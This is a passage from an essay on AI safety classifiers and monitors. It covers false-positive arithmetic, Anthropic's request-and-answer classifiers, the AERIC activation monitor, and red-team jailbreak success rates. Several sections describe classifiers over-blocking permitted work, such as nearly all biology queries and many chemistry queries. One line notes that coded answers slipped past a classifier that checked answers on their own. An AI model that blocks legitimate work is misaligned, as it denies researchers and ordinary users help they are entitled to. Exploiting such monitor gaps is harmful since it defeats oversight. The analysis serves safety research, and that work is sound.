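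Anthropic came close to flagging everybody when it launched its model Claude Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries and had a less capable model answer them instead. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced these switches by about 85%. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. This is roughly what we would expect from the housing example, since better training could help the classifier tell a question about a blood test from one about a virus, but not tell virologists apart by their purpose.

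### When repression looks like administration

Hall, who wrote the test of authoritarian requests, raises a similar objection to making models refuse them. An official might ask for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be legitimate public administration or part of a system of repression, depending on context the model can't see. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most institutional work.

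The objection also holds that democracies already control their officials through elections and courts, and that a private company that decides which government requests are acceptable puts its own judgement above theirs. Hall contrasts this with the view that models will do more and more of our work, so they need good values to avoid becoming tools for bad actors. He takes a position between the two, arguing that developers should make models able to recognize what they are helping to build, and that democratic, regulatory and contractual rules should determine what follows from that.

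The text of a request without context may not settle its purpose, but that doesn't excuse the failures Hall found in software work, where the files in front of the model made the purpose obvious. A system that lacks context can ask for it. An official could lie about what the scores are for, but the lie would give somebody a specific claim to check, as Naseer's story about a wedding did.

The question of authority is harder, because more information doesn't settle it. A government could show a model the whole file on a surveillance programme and insist that the programme is lawful. How much deference the government deserves presumably depends on whether its courts and voters can really stop it, and an intent classifier can't judge that.

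### A hundred harmful requests in a million

Even when harmful and harmless requests differ, most of the requests a classifier flags will be harmless if harm is rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. The real share depends on the product and on what counts as harmful, and outsiders rarely know it.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. If its recall is 40%, it also flags 40 harmful ones, so its precision is 40 / 10,039, or about 0.4%. If its recall is 99%, precision rises only to about 1%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b:

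precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Precision at 40% recall | Precision at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29% | 50% |

Higher recall is still valuable, since the better classifier misses 1 harmful request instead of 60. But only a lower false-positive rate makes much difference to people who are wrongly flagged, and the 1% rate at which Karne compared guards is far too high for a company that refuses every flagged request.

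Companies can do much better on a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million, including both correct flags and false alarms. If 100 in a million were harmful, at most 20% of the flags could be correct, and requests for help with such weapons are probably much rarer than that.

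Low precision is more tolerable when a flag leads only to a closer look. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, and most of the people who sent those requests would not have noticed. The closer look can also use evidence from outside the request.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

The rest of the conversation is the easiest evidence to get, because the company already has it. "Just stop, you've put up with it long enough" is sound advice if the conversation is about a bad gym membership, but not if it is about heart medication.

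*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for conversations like these, in which a polite reply can be harmful because of what came before it. The monitor reads the model's activations as the model writes its answer. At each token it computes three numbers and combines them:

score = f − α × c + β × r

Here f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, c measures evidence that the answer is safe and supportive, and r measures how far the answer has moved from the prompt in the direction unsafe answers usually take. The constants α and β set the weights. The monitor then averages each score with the earlier ones so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it.

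The researchers trained it mostly on explicit harm and tested it on two collections in which harm is often implicit. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random safe one.

| Monitor | DiaSafety (dialogue) | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| AERIC, reading a small Gemma 4 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.68 | 0.82 |
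| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.68 |

AERIC did best on both, but a score of 0.71 means it still ranks the pair in the wrong order almost three times in ten. Adding the evidence of safety, c, to f raised AUROC on Harmful Advice from 0.69 to 0.84. A monitor that checks only for danger tends to react to any emotionally intense conversation, even when the model is being helpful.

The researchers tested early warnings with a threshold that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe examples. AERIC raised an alarm during Qwen3-8B's first 64 output tokens on 64% of HarmBench requests and 68% of SocialHarmBench requests. With Gemma 4, the figures were 47% and 74%. Other guards flagged far fewer, but they used their own built-in thresholds, so the comparison isn't fair. A 10% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the million requests above, which is acceptable only if an alarm triggers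 another check.

AERIC's clearest advantage is speed. On average, it added 2.3% to the time needed to produce an answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard added 79%, and running WildGuard repeatedly on the growing answer more than tripled the time. The paper leaves open what a system should do after an alarm. The system might stop, ask a question, or call in a person.

### The answer the model would give

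The answer often shows what the sender would gain more clearly than the request does. An earlier Anthropic system checked requests and answers separately, and testers found that an answer in coded wording could pass when the classifier checked it without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with one that checks the request and the answer together as the model writes the answer.

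Paid testers attacked both systems. A serious weakness was a method that got substantial answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate, though two is too few for a precise comparison. The new design needed about 50% more computing power. Adding the low-compute probe as a first stage, along with other savings, cut the computing power needed to about a fortieth, and testers then found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

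The probe and the separate classifier also worked better together than alone, because they tended to make different mistakes, but Karne found almost no benefit from pairing monitors. Cunningham and colleagues trained both parts on the same narrow subject, had them monitor the answer, and gave the probe access to every layer of the model. Any of these choices might explain the difference.

Reading the model's answer wouldn't help with the 1,000 housing offices, because the model would write much the same schedule for each of them, and the schedule wouldn't show how the office had picked the tenants. Reading the answer suits weapons requests because hardly anybody has a good reason to need detailed instructions for a weapon. The classifier therefore doesn't have to settle the purpose to justify a refusal.

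### What the account did before

Several weak signals from one account can add up to a strong one. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to somebody planning harm, and the classifier flags 40% of that person's requests and 1% of everybody else's. Each flag multiplies the odds that the account is harmful by 40. After one flagged request the probability is about 0.4%, after two in a row about 14%, and after three about 86%.

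This arithmetic assumes that false alarms are independent, and they often aren't. A toxicologist whose vocabulary triggers the classifier once will trigger it again, so three flags may reflect only the same harmless vocabulary. An account's history is more informative when it contains different kinds of evidence, like the sales pitch that explained the code in OpenAI's Operation Peer Review.

Anthropic says its classifiers can detect some misuse, such as state espionage or data extortion, only by examining many requests together. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". To allow this, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, then deletes them automatically, except in rare cases where it has flagged them.

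Some users find the retention rule too intrusive. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 withheld their own prompts because of it. People with something private to discuss may also withhold prompts, and false-positive counts would not include them.

An account's history can also affect unrelated requests. According to OpenAI's help page, an account with many recent requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology may face extra checks on everything it sends to some GPT-5.6 models. The checks slow the answers and are temporary, though new flags extend them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, partly because not everyone would want to join OpenAI's programme for verified users. The later help page describes both kinds of check.

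### The files behind the request

Documents can reveal the purpose that a short request leaves out, as the program files did in Hall's software tests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's classifiers now cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memories, search results and content from connected services.

The same page warns that text the user didn't write can cause a block. A historian who uploads Korherr's report, or a lawyer who uploads the evidence in a poisoning case, has a lawful task but gives the classifier plenty of alarming material. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model usually answers after a block, and the user is notified. If the user switches back to the original model, the flagged text may still be in the conversation and trigger the classifier again.

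An organisation's files help least in settling the purpose of a request when the organisation is careful about what it records. Himmler's office corrected its own statistics so that the files would contain the approved wording, and an office today could keep the list of tenants on paper.

### Who is asking

Verified identity can help distinguish between people who send identical text. A request to test a program for security holes means something different when it comes from the company that owns the program than when it comes from a stranger.

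OpenAI may ask applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme about their organisation, their security work and what they want the model for. Approved users get fewer refusals for defensive work, and a stricter level of access covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. For biology, OpenAI also requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution, to separate credible users from people with no scientific need. Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program.

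Verification takes applicants' time and reduces their privacy. The identity check for individuals includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, turns down anyone under 18, and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. In one case, some approved users lost access because of a technical error at OpenAI and had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back. Some blocks still apply to approved users.

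Such programmes favour large institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. An independent researcher with the same purpose would have more trouble proving it.

Identity is also only indirect evidence of purpose. All 1,000 housing offices are real public authorities and would pass any identity check. Verification works best where harmful users are mostly outsiders who can't get a credible institution to vouch for them. It does little to stop a credible institution with a harmful plan.

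### A human reviewer

Human reviewers are useful because they can look things up, ask questions and notice explanations nobody anticipated.

Reviewing alerts is also slow. If each alert takes five minutes, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would produce roughly 10,000 false alarms per million requests, which would take more than 800 hours to review. The 500 flags per million that Cunningham and colleagues measured would take about 42 hours. A user who expects an answer in seconds won't wait for a review, so a company has to block the request in the meantime or let it through and investigate later.

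Review also means that a stranger reads the conversation. Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

This didn't satisfy some large customers, who have legal duties about who may see privileged documents or drug safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the compromise, in which Anthropic runs the detection but the customer's own staff handle the alerts, and Anthropic's employees don't review the conversations. That protects confidentiality and should work against a rogue employee. It may not work if the organisation itself is planning the harm, because the people handling the alerts work for that organisation.

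### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false-positive rate can be low even when most of the errors affect one group. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the model blocked almost every biology query. Anthropic did this deliberately, and many of those queries were the dual-use research it wanted to block, though presumably almost everyone who sent them was doing lawful work.

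Chemists had a milder version of the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related queries that the model itself had not refused. Cunningham and colleagues put that system's refusal rate on all traffic at 0.38%, so chemists seem to have had about nine times the usual risk of a block. The newer system's overall rate is about an eighth as high. Chemists' rate has probably fallen too, but perhaps not by as much, since the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

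To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before the model produces any output. Researchers therefore pay even when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake, though Anthropic says its false-positive rates are among the lowest in this category.

The best-known measurements of how classifiers treat minority dialects come from older systems built to detect offensive language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labeled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The bias came partly from the human labels. Annotators had been misled by the words alone, and they were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

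Guard models use newer technology and look for harmful requests instead of rude words, so the factor of two may not apply to them. But they also learn from human or AI labels, so the same mechanism could affect them. A developer can check by having native speakers rewrite harmless requests in different dialects and comparing the false-positive rates. XSTest can't show this because it tests responses to alarming words, not dialects.

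People who discuss sexuality or self-harm face a different risk, because they may use coded language on purpose. Firoozfar and colleagues show that when TikTok returns no results for a sexual term, some users write it in emoji. Someone who has learned to write this way on social media may well do the same with a chatbot.

Qwen3Guard treated indirect wording itself as a sign of harm when Karne retrained it without indirect harmless examples. A classifier like this would most affect people who write about sex or suicide in veiled terms, because nearly every request they make on these subjects would be subject to its higher false-positive rate for indirect wording.

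If a classifier misses a coded hint at suicide, the model may answer as though nothing were wrong. But refusing to talk after catching the hint may leave the person alone with the problem. The classifier's verdict would help only if the company used it to make the model respond with more care instead of blocking the conversation.
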